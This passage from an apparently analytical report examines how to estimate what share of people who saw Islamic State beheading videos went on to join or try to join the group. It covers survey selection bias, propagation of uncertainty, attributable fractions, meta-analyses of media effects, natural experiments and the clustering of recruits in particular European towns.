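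Most of these people were never likely recruits. In Redmond's analysis, the odds of having watched were about twice as high for Christians as for non-religious people, and viewing was more common among older people, heavy television watchers and those who already feared terrorism. People who watched a whole video most often did so to get information. The videos were partly meant to frighten this audience, so a yield based on it would be a poor measure of how well the group's propaganda worked on people who might have joined. Both surveys also left out anyone under 18, although some of the people who travelled to Syria were teenagers.

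### Why volunteers report more exposure

A later survey, reported in *Watching ISIS* (Cottee and Cunliffe, 2018), found that 57 per cent of respondents had seen an Islamic State video, a much higher figure. It collected about 3,000 responses between September 2016 and March 2017, mostly from Britain and North America. The figure is higher partly because the question covered any Islamic State video, not just beheadings. The question also explicitly excluded news clips, which made its wording better than Redmond's in that respect.

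The main problem is how Cottee and Cunliffe recruited respondents. They advertised the survey to students at their own university, on gaming sites and on Reddit, and asked colleagues elsewhere to pass it on. Some colleagues used it in classes on terrorism. Anyone who opened the survey learned that it would show clips from Islamic State videos. People who had already watched such videos were probably more willing to continue, and students on a terrorism course were more likely to have seen one.

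A simple formula shows how large this effect can be. If a share p of the population has seen a video, and those people are r times as likely as everyone else to take part, the share in the survey will be:

s = rp / (rp + 1 − p)

If 25 per cent of young adults had seen a video and were four times as likely as the rest to take part in the survey, 57 per cent of respondents would have seen one (1 / (1 + 0.75)). The result would be the same if only 10 per cent had seen one but they were 12 times as likely to take part. Tripling the number of respondents would not correct the estimate, because the new respondents would have the same bias. Cottee and Cunliffe acknowledged that the high figures might reflect the quirks of their sample.

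The survey also missed much of the audience the group most wanted to reach. Only 135 respondents said they were Muslim. One community project told the researchers that its members would be afraid to open the videos on their own devices in case the police examined them. Such fear makes any survey of exposure least reliable among the group's intended audience, who matter most for estimating a conversion yield.

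The survey is more useful for showing how people came across the videos. Among those who had seen one, 46 per cent had searched for it, 38 per cent had stumbled on it and 8 per cent had followed a link someone sent them. Counting only those who searched would therefore cut E by more than half. Searching did not indicate support, though, since 93 per cent of all respondents had a negative view of the group and only about 1 per cent a positive one.

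The answers also give a rough value for v. About 46 per cent of those who had seen a video had seen more than ten. The lowest number in each answer category implies an average of at least six videos per viewer. If YouTube's viewers in 2018 had watched at that rate, the 163,391 views would have come from about 25,000 people. This is only an illustration, because the survey asked about lifetime viewing on any site and its volunteers were probably unusually heavy viewers.

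### Search and browsing records

Browsing records show what people watched without relying on their memory or their understanding of a survey question. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist* (2022) used the browser activity of 1,181 people to see which YouTube channels they watched. Although 91 per cent visited YouTube, only 6 per cent watched any video from a channel the researchers classed as extremist. Channels they classed as "alternative" reached 15 per cent.

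Only 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. Among everyone who had watched at least one video in either category, the median time on extremist channels was 0.6 minutes a week. E is ten times as large if it counts everyone who opened an extremist video rather than only the heavy viewers. If repeated viewing is what persuades people, the smaller group is the relevant one.

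That smaller group, however, is only about seven people. If three of them had refused to share their data, the measured viewing time could have fallen by about a third. A sample of 1,181 would also probably miss rarer kinds of exposure, such as a private extremist channel that one person in 10,000 belongs to. People who agree to such tracking may differ from those who refuse, and records from a computer's browser can miss what people watch on their phones.

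Search records can cover far more people, but they count queries, and one person can make dozens. They don't show why someone searched. After the murder of a hostage, a search for his name might come from a reporter, a worried relative of another captive, or someone looking for the video. Search records would also leave out the people in Cottee and Cunliffe's survey who stumbled on a video or followed a link.

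### How many young people see extremist content now

Exposure figures in recent surveys of young people range from 11 to 82 per cent, largely because the surveys ask about different things. Microsoft's *Global Online Safety Survey 2025* (2025) gives the lowest figure, 11 per cent for terrorist and violent extremist content, in its list of the main online risks that teenagers face. The same list gives 36 per cent for hate speech.

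Broader questions produce much higher numbers. According to The Brussels Times' *Young people in EU face rising tide of online hostility*, the EU's statistics office found that 53.7 per cent of internet users aged 16 to 24 had seen hostile or degrading messages in a three-month period in 2025. The share fell steadily with age after 35, to 28.1 per cent of those aged 65 to 74. In the Youth Endowment Fund's *Posting, protests and polarisation*, a survey of nearly 11,000 children aged 13 to 17 in England and Wales, 82 per cent had seen posts in the past year about harming specific groups, such as migrants.

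The 11 per cent figure is the closest match for calculating a yield, because it is the only one of these that refers to terrorist content. But it combines every movement and does not separate chance exposure from deliberate viewing.

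## Calculating a yield and its uncertainty

About 300 Americans joined or tried to join jihadist groups in Syria and Iraq. Dividing that number by the number of Americans who watched the Islamic State's beheading videos gives a raw yield of about 5 to 25 per million, depending on what counts as watching. The example below keeps A at 300 and changes only the denominator.

*The Travelers*, the study by George Washington University's Program on Extremism that identified 64 arrivals, attributes the figure of 300 to the FBI and applies it to everyone who left or tried to leave since 2011 to fight in Syria or Iraq. *Trends in the Return and Prosecution of ISIS Foreign Terrorist Fighters*, from ICCT, a research centre in The Hague, also gives about 300, but only for the Islamic State and for 2013 to 2019. Both figures probably rest on the same total, in which case ICCT's description is too narrow.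 *The Travelers* found that 53 of its 64 travellers ended up with the Islamic State, and that at least 50 of about 80 people arrested for attempting to travel had been trying to join it. Applying the combined share to the 300 would leave about 215, which would lower every rate below by more than a quarter.

The Department of Commerce's *Estimates of the Voting Age Population for 2014* (2015) put the adult population at 245,273,438. The shares who watched come from the Redmond and HuffPost surveys. For Muslim adults, the table uses the Pew Research Center's 2017 estimate, which combined Pew's own survey with census data on country of birth because the US census has no question about religion.

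| Denominator | People | Rate per million | One person in | Question the rate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 245 million | 1.2 | 818,000 | How rare was joining, or trying to, among Americans? |
| Saw part or all of a beheading video, including news clips (25%) | 61 million | 4.9 | 204,000 | How many acted per million people who saw any of the footage? |
| Watched a beheading (9%) | 22 million | 13.6 | 74,000 | How many acted per million who watched a killing? |
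| Watched a whole video (5%) | 12 million | 24.5 | 41,000 | How many acted per million who watched to the end? |
| Muslim adults | 2.15 million | 140 | 7,200 | How rare was joining, or trying to, among American Muslims? |

The rates for all adults and for Muslim adults are base rates, because their denominators include people whether or not they saw any recruitment material. The rate for Muslim adults would be about 150 per million if it used the 2014 population, since Pew's estimate for 2011 was only 1.8 million.

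The other three rates assume that all 300 people had watched. Nobody has checked this, and the assumption gets harder to believe as the definition narrows. If only half of the 300 had watched a whole video, the yield for that group would be about 12 per million instead of 24.5.

The years do not match either, because the 300 includes people who left from 2011 onwards and the first beheading video came out in August 2014. The FBI's running total was above 150 in February 2015, so it added roughly 150 people after that. An unknown number of the earlier 150 had left before the first video. The number who acted after the first video is probably between 150 and 300, although officials may have learned late of some earlier departures.

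Published rates can differ greatly from these. The Program on Extremism gives 0.018 travellers per 1,000 Muslims, or 18 per million, about an eighth of the 140 per million in the table. It counts only the 64 people who arrived, which accounts for a factor of 4.7, and most of the remaining factor of 1.7 comes from including children in the denominator.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Sampling error accounts for only a small part of the uncertainty in the yield. With 3,341 respondents, Redmond's 5 per cent has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points either way, or slightly more after weighting. The yield for whole-video viewers, estimated at 24.5 per million, could therefore be anywhere from about 21 to 29 per million. Widening the definition of a viewer to anyone who saw part of a video changes the yield by a factor of five.

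Ranges this wide are easier to handle on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100. The midpoint of a range on this scale is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of its lowest and highest values.

Suppose we want to know how many people acted per million who saw some of an original video. A, the number who acted, is between 150 and 300. E, the number who saw some of the video, is between 22 million, the people who said they had watched a killing, and 61 million, which includes people who saw only news clips. The lowest yield is 150 divided by 61 million, or 2.5 per million, and the highest is 300 divided by 22 million, or 13.6 per million. Their geometric mean is 5.8. Their arithmetic mean is higher, at 8, because it gives the high end more weight.

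Those ends are reached only if both counts are wrong in the worst direction at once. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor of uncertainty f is:

ln f = √((ln f_A)² + (ln f_E)²)

A is uncertain by a factor of 1.41 either side of its midpoint, and E by a factor of 1.67. Together they give a factor of 1.85, which narrows the range to between 3.1 and 10.7 per million. The rates in the whole table run from 1.2 to 140 because they measure different things, so it would be a mistake to combine them all in this way, and their average would not measure any of those things.

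### Multiplying stage by stage

When no one has counted A for the outcome of interest, an analyst can multiply the rates for each stage:

Y = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p must be the share of people at one stage who go on to the next. For example, the rate at which Americans who saw the footage later came home from Syria to plot an attack is the product of three shares. About 4.9 per million viewers left for Syria or tried to. Bergen and colleagues found that 27 of 94 such people, or 29 per cent, reached Syria. *The Travelers*, by Meleagrou-Hitchens, Hughes and Clifford, cites Hegghammer and Nesser's finding that 11 of about 4,000 Western travellers, or one in 360, were involved in plots at home. Multiplying the three shares gives about four per billion viewers, or an expected 0.24 people among 61 million viewers.

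If 29 per cent of the 300 arrived, that is 86 people. *The Islamic State in America* (Vidino, Hughes and Clifford, 2022) puts the number who travelled at more than 80, which is consistent with this intermediate result. The final result is harder to test. The expected number of returnees who plot an attack is 0.24, which gives a 21 per cent chance of at least one. One American returnee is known to have plotted an attack, but he came home in June 2014, two months before the first beheading video, so he cannot count towards the video's yield.

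The estimate for the last stage also depends heavily on using a rate from the right period. Hegghammer's earlier rate, for 1990 to 2010, was at most one in nine, which would have predicted almost ten plotters among the 86 arrivals.

Each of these stages at least has a count behind it. When the stages are guesses, their errors multiply too. Suppose each of five guesses could be three times too high or too low. If all five are off by that much in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, so the highest possible answer is about 59,000 times the lowest. If the errors are independent, the usual range is narrower, a factor of about 12 (3 to the power √5) either way, but the top is still 136 times the bottom. Independence is often doubtful, because someone who thinks propaganda is powerful will tend to guess high at every stage.

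A wide range also pulls the average yield above the median. If the logarithm of the yield follows a bell curve and the 12-fold range covers 95 per cent of it, the average is 2.2 times the median. The expected number of recruits is therefore the audience multiplied by the average yield, and using the median instead would give less than half that number.

### When nobody acts

Some counts come out at zero. None of the 12 Americans known to have returned from Syria and Iraq carried out an attack in the United States, but the true rate need not be zero. If each of n people independently acts with probability p, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 per cent bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

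p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 12 returnees it gives 25 per cent, and the exact formula, which is better for such a small group, gives 22 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about one attacker in five returnees. Showing that the rate was below one in 360 would take about 1,080 returnees and no attacks.

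Estimating a yield per viewer takes a far larger sample. A study that followed 3,341 people, the number Redmond surveyed, and saw none of them leave for Syria could rule out only yields above about 900 per million. Ruling out yields above 5 per million would take 600,000 viewers, again with none leaving.

The rule assumes that the researcher would have noticed any event and that people act independently, but friends who travel together do not. The researcher also has to choose the outcome in advance. One of the 12 later returned to Syria and carried out a suicide bombing there, so the count is zero for attacks in the United States but one for attacks anywhere.

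A count of one is nearly as uninformative. Maine had one traveller and about 2,000 Muslims, a rate of 0.5 per 1,000, or 28 times the national rate. But one observed case is compatible with an expected number from 0.025 to 5.6, so Maine's underlying rate could be as low as 0.013 per 1,000, which is below the national rate. For this reason, Meleagrou-Hitchens and colleagues excluded states with fewer than two travellers from their ranking.

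### Common errors and how to spot them

The clearest sign that the years do not match is someone in the count who acted before the exposure. Nicole Mansfield is one of the 64 travellers in the George Washington University study, but she died in Syria in May 2013, 15 months before the first beheading video.

Rates being compared can also have denominators from different years. Dividing the count by the published rate recovers the denominator. For the national rate of 0.018 per 1,000, this gives about 3.6 million Muslims, close to Pew's 2017 figure of 3.45 million for all ages. The study's state rates, however, use Muslim populations from 2010. Minnesota's rate of 0.417 per 1,000 is 23 times the published national rate, but recalculating the national rate with Pew's 2011 estimate of 2.75 million Muslims lowers the ratio to about 18.

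It is easy to use a survey from the wrong country by mistake when the same company polls in several. YouGov (2014), which also ran the HuffPost poll, found three days after the video of James Foley's murder went online that 2 per cent of British people had watched all of it. Applied to American adults, that share would give 4.9 million viewers and a yield of 61 per million, two and a half times the figure based on Redmond. The only way to catch this mistake is to check in the survey itself who was asked, when, and about which video.

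Counting each view as a separate person makes the yield too low. Warning signs include an audience estimate that is larger than the population it came from, or one that grows whenever someone reposts the same video.

Analysts sometimes count deaths instead of perpetrators, because attack databases and news reports lead with the death toll. The Paris attacks of November 2015 killed 130 people, and Bergen and colleagues counted ten key perpetrators, so this error would multiply the attack's contribution to A by 13. A sign of the error is a yield that rises sharply after one deadly attack while the number of suspects hardly changes.

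The last error is applying a rate per viewer to people who never watched. Multiplying the rate of 24.5 per million people who watched the whole video by all 245 million adults gives 6,000 recruits, 20 times the count used to calculate the rate. Multiplying a yield by its denominator should always return the original count.

### The raw yield as a ceiling

Even without correcting for self-selection, the raw yield is an upper limit on the causal yield, because the number who would have acted anyway, A₀, cannot be negative. If 4.9 people acted per million who saw the footage, the footage cannot have caused more than 4.9 per million to act. Counting all 300 recruits keeps this limit valid, because including any who never watched can only raise it.

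The upper limit is too low if A leaves out people who acted, and the 300 excludes domestic plotters who never tried to travel. Meleagrou-Hitchens and colleagues report that, at the start of 2017, 32 per cent of legal cases linked to the Islamic State involved people plotting attacks at home. Vidino and colleagues count 239 alleged supporters charged between 2014 and 2019. If the same share of them plotted attacks at home, including them would add about 76 people and raise the upper limit from 4.9 to 6.1 per million. Some of these people may already be among the 300, and other plotters may never have come to the authorities' attention.

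An overcounted audience also makes the ceiling too low. Leaving out the respondents who cited television news reduces the audience to about 42 million and raises the ceiling to 7.2 per million. An analyst who instead used the 57 per cent from Cottee and Cunliffe's volunteer survey would get a ceiling of 2.1 per million, and might wrongly reject a true causal yield of 3 or 4 per million.

Propaganda that deters people causes a less obvious problem. In an invented example, ten million people see a campaign and 40 of them act, a raw yield of 4 per million. The campaign's battle footage wins over another 50 people, but its beheading videos then put them off. Those 50 are not counted in A, but without the beheading videos the battle footage would have had a causal yield of at least 5 per million. So 4 per million is a valid ceiling for the campaign as people saw it, but not for its most persuasive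 part.

The ceiling is also an average over everyone exposed, and some groups may have had a much higher yield. If a quarter of Muslim adults had watched some of the footage, as in the rest of the population, and all 300 recruits were among those viewers, the ceiling for that group would be about 560 per million. Redmond's survey doesn't show what share of Muslim adults actually watched, because it grouped Muslims with all other non-Christian religions.

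## Separating persuasion from self-selection

Estimating the causal yield from the raw yield requires comparing people who saw the material with similar people who never did. Some well-known collections of cases have no such comparison.

The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremists & Online Propaganda* covers 168 extremists who consumed official material from groups such as the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. At least 26 carried out or helped with an attack, at least 52 more tried to, and at least 57 tried to join a group abroad. The Counter Extremism Project concludes that such material has helped to convince people to travel and to kill.

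The list cannot support that conclusion, because it includes only people who had consumed propaganda. It would contain the same 168 names whether the propaganda had persuaded all of them or none. Dividing 26 by 168 gives 15 per cent, which overstates the yield because the list leaves out the millions who watched and did nothing. It also leaves out extremists who acted without seeing any official material. Some of the 168 may have looked for propaganda after making up their minds. At least 25 of them had accessed instructions for violence, which someone who had already decided on an attack might search for.

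### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they ask how many of the lung cancers among smokers are due to smoking. They use the attributable fraction:

AF = (RR − 1) / RR

The relative risk, RR, is the risk of action among exposed people divided by the risk among comparable unexposed people. If RR is 1, exposure made no difference and AF is zero. If RR is 2, half of the exposed people who acted would not have done so without the exposure. Multiplying the raw yield by AF gives the causal yield, because A₀, the number who would have acted anyway, is A divided by RR.

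The word "comparable" is important here. In the invented example below, a million people either see a video or do not, and only 10,000 have any inclination towards the cause.

| Group | People | Acted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined, saw the video | 5,000 | 15 | 3 per 1,000 |
| Inclined, did not see it | 5,000 | 10 | 2 per 1,000 |
| Not inclined, saw the video | 195,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Not inclined, did not see it | 795,000 | 0 | 0 |

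An analyst who cannot tell who was already inclined sees 15 actors among 200,000 viewers and 10 among 800,000 non-viewers. The rates are 7.5 and 1.25 per 100,000, so the relative risk appears to be 6 and the attributable fraction 83 per cent. Comparing only the inclined people gives a relative risk of 1.5 and an attributable fraction of 33 per cent. The video therefore caused five of the 15 to act, a causal yield of 2.5 per 100,000 viewers. The first estimate is too high because half of the inclined people saw the video but only a fifth of everyone else did.

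The fraction also depends on how long the study follows people. If a video leads someone to leave for Syria this year instead of next year, that person counts as recruited by the video in a one-year study but not in a ten-year study.

### Experiments and surveys

Researchers can estimate RR with experiments or with surveys that measure exposure and attitudes together. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, pooled both kinds in the 53-study review that found only a very small effect from a single exposure. Only four were experiments, with 12 samples and 3,196 participants in total, and the other 49 were observational.

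In the experiments, people who saw the supposedly radicalising material scored on average 0.08 standard deviations higher (g = 0.08) on support for political violence than people who saw something neutral. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.19, so the true effect could be zero. Among people with aggressive dispositions, the estimate was 0.13, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.25.

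Even the 0.08 is uncertain. When Wolfowicz and colleagues adjusted for studies that probably went unpublished, it fell to 0.04. It also averages two sets of results that disagree. The eight samples with usable group averages gave 0.19, while the four with only regression results gave −0.10. Only one of the four experiments behind the figure used an Islamic State video, which was about six minutes long. The others used news stories, violent political messages, or clips from action films and protest coverage, so the pooled figure mostly measures the effect of ordinary media.

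The surveys show larger associations, measured by the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1. Radical attitudes had essentially no correlation with watching television (0.01), but they had a correlation of 0.24 with coming across radical content online and 0.22 with actively seeking it out. For violent behaviour, the correlation was 0.23 with coming across the content and 0.28 with seeking it out. *The Role of Media Exposure in Youth Radicalization*, a later meta-analysis of 26 studies and 49,552 people under 26, found an overall correlation of 0.13 across all kinds of media. The association was stronger for online media and for extremist content.

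Self-selection could produce all of these correlations. Wolfowicz and colleagues judged most of the studies to be of low quality, and nearly all the surveys measured exposure and attitudes at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. One study that followed people over time and controlled for their earlier beliefs found no relationship between exposure to violence in the media and later radical attitudes. Similarly, simple correlations for general media use averaged 0.11, but estimates that controlled for other factors averaged zero.

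One long-running study is too little evidence to settle the matter in favour of self-selection, and statistical controls can remove a real effect along with a false one. If someone's earlier beliefs came from earlier propaganda, for example, controlling for those beliefs hides part of the propaganda's effect. The reviewers thought it about equally possible that radical content creates radicals and that it mainly gives existing ones confirmation and company. Even in the second case, propaganda could still have a causal role, since confirmation might turn a sympathiser into an attacker.

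### What a small shift does to a rare outcome

An effect as small as a g of 0.08 could matter for an outcome as rare as terrorism. Suppose people's propensity to act follows a bell curve, and only those above a very high threshold act. If 1 person in 100,000 acts, the threshold is 4.26 standard deviations above the average. If propaganda then permanently shifts the whole curve up by 0.08 standard deviations, the threshold is only 4.18 standard deviations above the new average, and 1.43 people in 100,000 act, an increase of about 40 per cent.

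This happens because a bell curve falls steeply at its edges, so there are many more people just below the threshold than above it. The proportional rise is larger for rarer acts. The same shift adds 31 per cent to an outcome that affects 1 person in 1,000 and 48 per cent to one that affects 1 in a million.

The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates. It also replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve, which looks similar in the middle but has thicker tails. In each case, 1 person in 100,000 would act without the propaganda. The last row converts the correlation of 0.24 into an approximate shift, as if none of the correlation came from self-selection.

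| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Source of the shift | Acting per 100,000, bell curve | Acting per 100,000, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | Experiments, low end of the interval | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.04 | Experiments, adjusted for missing studies | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| 0.08 | Experiments, pooled estimate | 1.43 | 1.16 |
| 0.13 | Experiments, people with aggressive dispositions | 1.78 | 1.27 |
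| 0.19 | Experiments, high end of the interval | 2.30 | 1.41 |
| 0.49 | Surveys, correlation of 0.24 treated as wholly causal | 8.0 | 2.4 |

An RR of 1.43 corresponds to an attributable fraction of 30 per cent. Applying that fraction to the raw yield of 4.9 per million Americans who saw any of the beheading footage gives a causal yield of about 1.5 per million, or roughly 90 of the 300 who left or tried to. The logistic curve gives about 0.7 per million. If the survey correlation were wholly causal and the bell curve correct, nearly nine in ten of the 300 would have left or tried to because of the footage.

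### Testing the assumptions

Changing only the assumed shape of the curve reduces the rise from 43 per cent to 16 per cent. No survey of ordinary size can show which shape is right, because the rise depends on the extreme tail and nearly everyone surveyed falls in the middle of the distribution. A sample of 3,196 people would contain, on average, 0.03 people with a propensity beyond the 1-in-100,000 threshold.

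The calculation also moves everyone by the same amount, but an average of 0.08 could hide very different individual responses. If nine people in ten do not respond and the tenth moves by 0.8, the average is still 0.08, but the number who act rises to about 3.5 times its original level, provided the responsive people are spread evenly across the population. However, people close to the threshold may have already seen so much similar material that one more video has no effect on them, in which case the average could be 0.08 with no additional attacks.

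Another weakness is that the experiments measured the effect of a single exposure, and a change in someone's answers straight after a video may not last a week. If the effect lasts one week and people are equally likely to act in any week of the year, the 43 per cent rise for that week becomes 0.8 per cent over the year. Repeated exposure could make the effect larger. If each of ten viewings permanently shifted the curve by 0.08, the total shift of 0.8 would multiply the number who act by about 26. There is no evidence that exposures add up like this, but a trial with one exposure cannot rule it out.

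Finally, the experiments measured attitudes, and most people with radical attitudes never act. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.30 between radical attitudes and radical behaviour. If propaganda works only by changing attitudes, and that correlation is wholly causal, a shift of 0.08 in attitudes becomes a shift of 0.024 in the propensity to act. Under the bell curve, the rise is then 11 per cent instead of 43. But propaganda might also affect behaviour directly, for instance by telling a person who already approves of violence to act now.

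The 40 per cent figure is not much use as an estimate, because it rests on many assumptions, some of which push it up and others down. It does show that, contrary to a common inference, propaganda with a tiny average effect on attitudes could still have a noticeable effect on violence. The experiments have not settled the argument because their margin of error is too wide to distinguish no effect from a 40 per cent rise in attacks.

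### Recruits who met nobody in person

Another approach is to use case files to count the recruits who were influenced only by the internet. A high share would suggest that propaganda is powerful in its own right. Published shares range from 2 to 35 per cent, mostly because researchers define "online" differently.

The lowest figure comes from GNET, which found that eight (2 per cent) of the 439 jihadists who carried out or plotted attacks in eight Western countries from 2014 to 2020 had radicalised through online exposure without social contact. Another 18 per cent had radicalised mostly online, but in contact with like-minded people or a recruiter, and 54 per cent had radicalised mostly offline, often through friends or relatives.

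The 2 per cent is closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because GNET put people in this category only if the authorities had publicly described them that way. All eight had completed their attacks, although nobody died in them, whereas most people in every other category had been stopped beforehand. Investigators may look harder for a missing accomplice after an attack than after an early arrest, and so be readier to say publicly that there was none. The researchers could not classify about 17 per cent of the 439. If all of those had radicalised alone with propaganda, the share would be 19 per cent.

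Interviews with members of the Islamic State seem to give a much higher figure. In the 236 interviews that Speckhard and Ellenberg (2020) drew on for *Is Internet Recruitment Enough to Seduce a Vulnerable Individual Into Terrorism?*, 17.7 per cent of the men and 21.1 per cent of the women said that internet recruitment alone had brought them to Syria or Iraq. The sample also includes people who already lived in those countries, and the article's other percentages imply that the share among men who came from abroad was at least 28 per cent.

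But "alone" here means that nobody recruited them face to face. It includes people who spent months talking to a recruiter online, and people whose friends or relatives messaged them from Syria. A Pakistani engineer held out for about two months of conversation before he agreed to go. An Irish woman relied on a trusted online mentor to explain away the group's brutality. Kimberly Pullman, a Canadian who married a member online, told the interviewer, "It was not propaganda that worked on us", and added that many of them had never seen the videos. Under GNET's definitions, most of the people the article describes would count as "mostly online", and the 18 per cent in that category is almost the same as the interview figure.

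Self-reports can be biased in either direction. A prisoner who hopes to go home has a reason to describe himself as the victim of a clever recruiter. Offenders can also understate how much they were influenced. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite interviews in which imprisoned terrorism offenders said that the media had little influence on their own views but a great deal on other people's.

*Terrorism and the internet* (Binder and Kenyon, 2022) used assessments that prison and probation staff in England and Wales had written, in most cases after interviewing the offender. Of 235 convicted extremists, 12 per cent had radicalised mainly online, 40 per cent mainly offline and 48 per cent through both. The paper also cites a Spanish study of people arrested for jihadist activity, which put the online share at 35 per cent, the highest in the paper's comparison. That figure covers only the 119 of 178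 cases that the Spanish researchers could classify. If none of the others had radicalised online, the share would be 24 per cent.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how many people each study classed as a mixture of online and offline, which was 9 per cent in GNET's data and 48 per cent in England and Wales. Leaving out the mixed and unknown cases, the online share is about 25 per cent in GNET's data and 23 per cent in England and Wales, so these two studies seem to differ mainly in when they call a case mixed. The Spanish figure is still much higher, at almost 60 per cent, so classification cannot explain all of the disagreement. The samples also cover different people. GNET's consists of attackers and plotters, the England and Wales sample of convicted offenders of every ideology, and the Spanish sample of arrested jihadists.

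People who radicalised online also seem to have been less dangerous. Binder and Kenyon report that staff rated 15 per cent of the online group as high in intent to offend again, against 36 per cent of the offline group and 48 per cent of the mixed group. For capability, meaning skills, training and contacts, 5 per cent of the online group had the top rating, against 41 per cent of the offline group. An estimate of how many operatives a movement gains should therefore not treat an online recruit as equal to one who has a network. However, some of the online group may have been at an earlier stage when the police arrested them.

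None of these percentages is an attributable fraction, meaning the share of cases that would not have happened without a given influence. A man recruited by his brother might have refused had he not also watched the videos, and a man who watched the videos alone might have found another route to the same act without them. The percentages are still relevant to an influencer that only broadcasts. If the 2 per cent applied to the 300 Americans, about six would have acted on propaganda without any contact, or 0.1 per million people who saw the footage. The upper figure of 19 per cent gives 0.9 per million.

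### Natural experiments

Researchers can also look for events that change who sees propaganda, or when, for reasons unrelated to who is inclined to violence. In these natural experiments, they can measure real attacks.

Mitts (2018), in *From Isolation to Radicalization*, partly separated persuasion from self-selection. She collected the tweets of about 15,000 Islamic State activists and their 1.6 million followers, and estimated where the users lived. About 175,000 were in France, Britain, Germany and Belgium. She compared users in areas with different levels of support for far-right parties, which she used as a measure of local hostility to Muslims. Since everyone in the sample was an activist or followed one, exposure was roughly constant, and she could study why some exposed people radicalized more than others.

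In Mitts's data, a far-right vote one percentage point higher was associated with a 6 per cent higher chance that activist groups had flagged a user as an Islamic State supporter. This was a difference of 0.3 users per 1,000, against an average of 5 per 1,000. Two of her other measures, suspension by Twitter and the number of Islamic State accounts followed, had no statistically significant link with the vote. Mitts states that the main association is not evidence of causation. Hostility may push people towards the group, but visible support for the group may also push their neighbours towards the far right.

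Her evidence on timing is more convincing. After terrorist attacks, propaganda releases and anti-Muslim protests, pro-Islamic State tweeting rose more in areas with a high far-right vote, but not in areas with high unemployment. Votes and unemployment do not change from one day to the next, so they cannot by themselves explain a sudden rise. However, existing supporters would be expected to share new propaganda, so a rise in tweeting after a release may not show that anyone was persuaded. If local hostility does change how exposed people respond, the same video has a different causal yield in different towns.

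The effect of propaganda also depends on its content. *Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns* (Mitts, Phillips and Walter, 2022) compared how Twitter users responded to different kinds of video. Videos about the benefits of joining increased online support for ISIS, while videos of brutal violence reduced it, except among the most committed users. The beheading videos may therefore have had a negative causal yield among most of their viewers.

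*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) studied physical attacks on refugees in Germany. Attacks rose in weeks with more anti-refugee posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany, especially in towns where more people used Facebook. The same news event might have provoked both the posts and the attacks. But the link weakened when Facebook or the local internet connection failed. Potential attackers do not choose when a network breaks down, so self-selection is a poor explanation for the weakening. However, an outage cuts off propaganda but also stops people from organising with each other, and it might only delay attacks.

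The largest effect on violence comes from Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM urged listeners to attack the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compares prosecutions for taking part in the genocide across these villages, and attributes about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or roughly 10 per cent of the total. For militia violence, more of the effect came from reception in neighbouring villages than from reception in the village itself.

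Straus (2007), in *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, had earlier rejected the idea that the station was a main cause of the genocide. He examined where, when and what it broadcast, interviewed perpetrators, and concluded that radio had some effect but only alongside other pressures. The two results can be reconciled, because a cause that accounts for 10 per cent of the perpetrators leaves 90 per cent to other causes. The 10 per cent estimate is also uncertain, because a signal map shows who could hear the station rather than who listened, and prosecutions may not match participation equally well in every village.

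The 51,000 also can't properly be converted into a yield for online propaganda, because in Rwanda the government, the army and local officials were already organising the killing, and refusing to join in could be dangerous. About half a million people took part in a country of roughly seven million, so the station was broadcasting to a population in which participation was thousands of times more common than among Americans who saw the Islamic State's videos.

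## Correcting for clusters of recruits in towns and friendship networks

Anyone in Europe with an internet connection could watch the Islamic State's videos, but a few towns and districts supplied far more than their share of the Europeans who went to fight. The usual yield calculation doesn't account for this clustering, because it treats each recruit as a separate event.

### Where the recruits came from

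Perliger and Milton found a home city for 854 of the people they studied, and about 70 per cent of those (595) came from the same city as at least one other person in the dataset. Two recruits could easily both come from a city as large as London by chance, so the number of recruits per head of population is better evidence of clustering than this percentage.

The table uses Perliger and Milton's counts for every place except Lisleby, which is not on their list. The figures for Lisleby, a district of Fredrikstad, Norway, come from the New York Times report *A Norway Town and Its Pipeline to Jihad in Syria* (Higgins, 2015). The other populations are rounded figures for about 2015.

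| Place | Recruits identified | Population | Recruits per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisleby, Norway | At least 8 | 6,000 | 133 |
| Lunel, France | 12 | 26,000 | 46 |
| Vilvoorde, Belgium | 11 | 42,000 | 26 |
| Dinslaken, Germany | 9 | 67,000 | 13 |
| Molenbeek, Belgium | 10 | 95,000 | 11 |
| London, UK | 38 | 8.6 million | 0.4 |

London has the most names of any city in Perliger and Milton's list, but Lunel has about 100 times as many per resident. Press coverage may explain some of that difference, since reporters probably searched harder for names in towns that were already notorious, but it cannot explain all of it. Perliger and Milton cite an estimate of 1,550 fighters for all of France, named or not, which is about 2.3 per 100,000 people. Lunel's rate is 20 times that, even counting only its 12 named recruits.

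Antwerp, Brussels, Vilvoorde and Molenbeek account for 83 of the 149 people in the dataset, or 56 per cent, but only about 15 per cent of Belgium's population. This is partly because many Belgian Muslims live in Brussels and Antwerp. Rates per Muslim resident would be a fairer comparison and would probably show less clustering.

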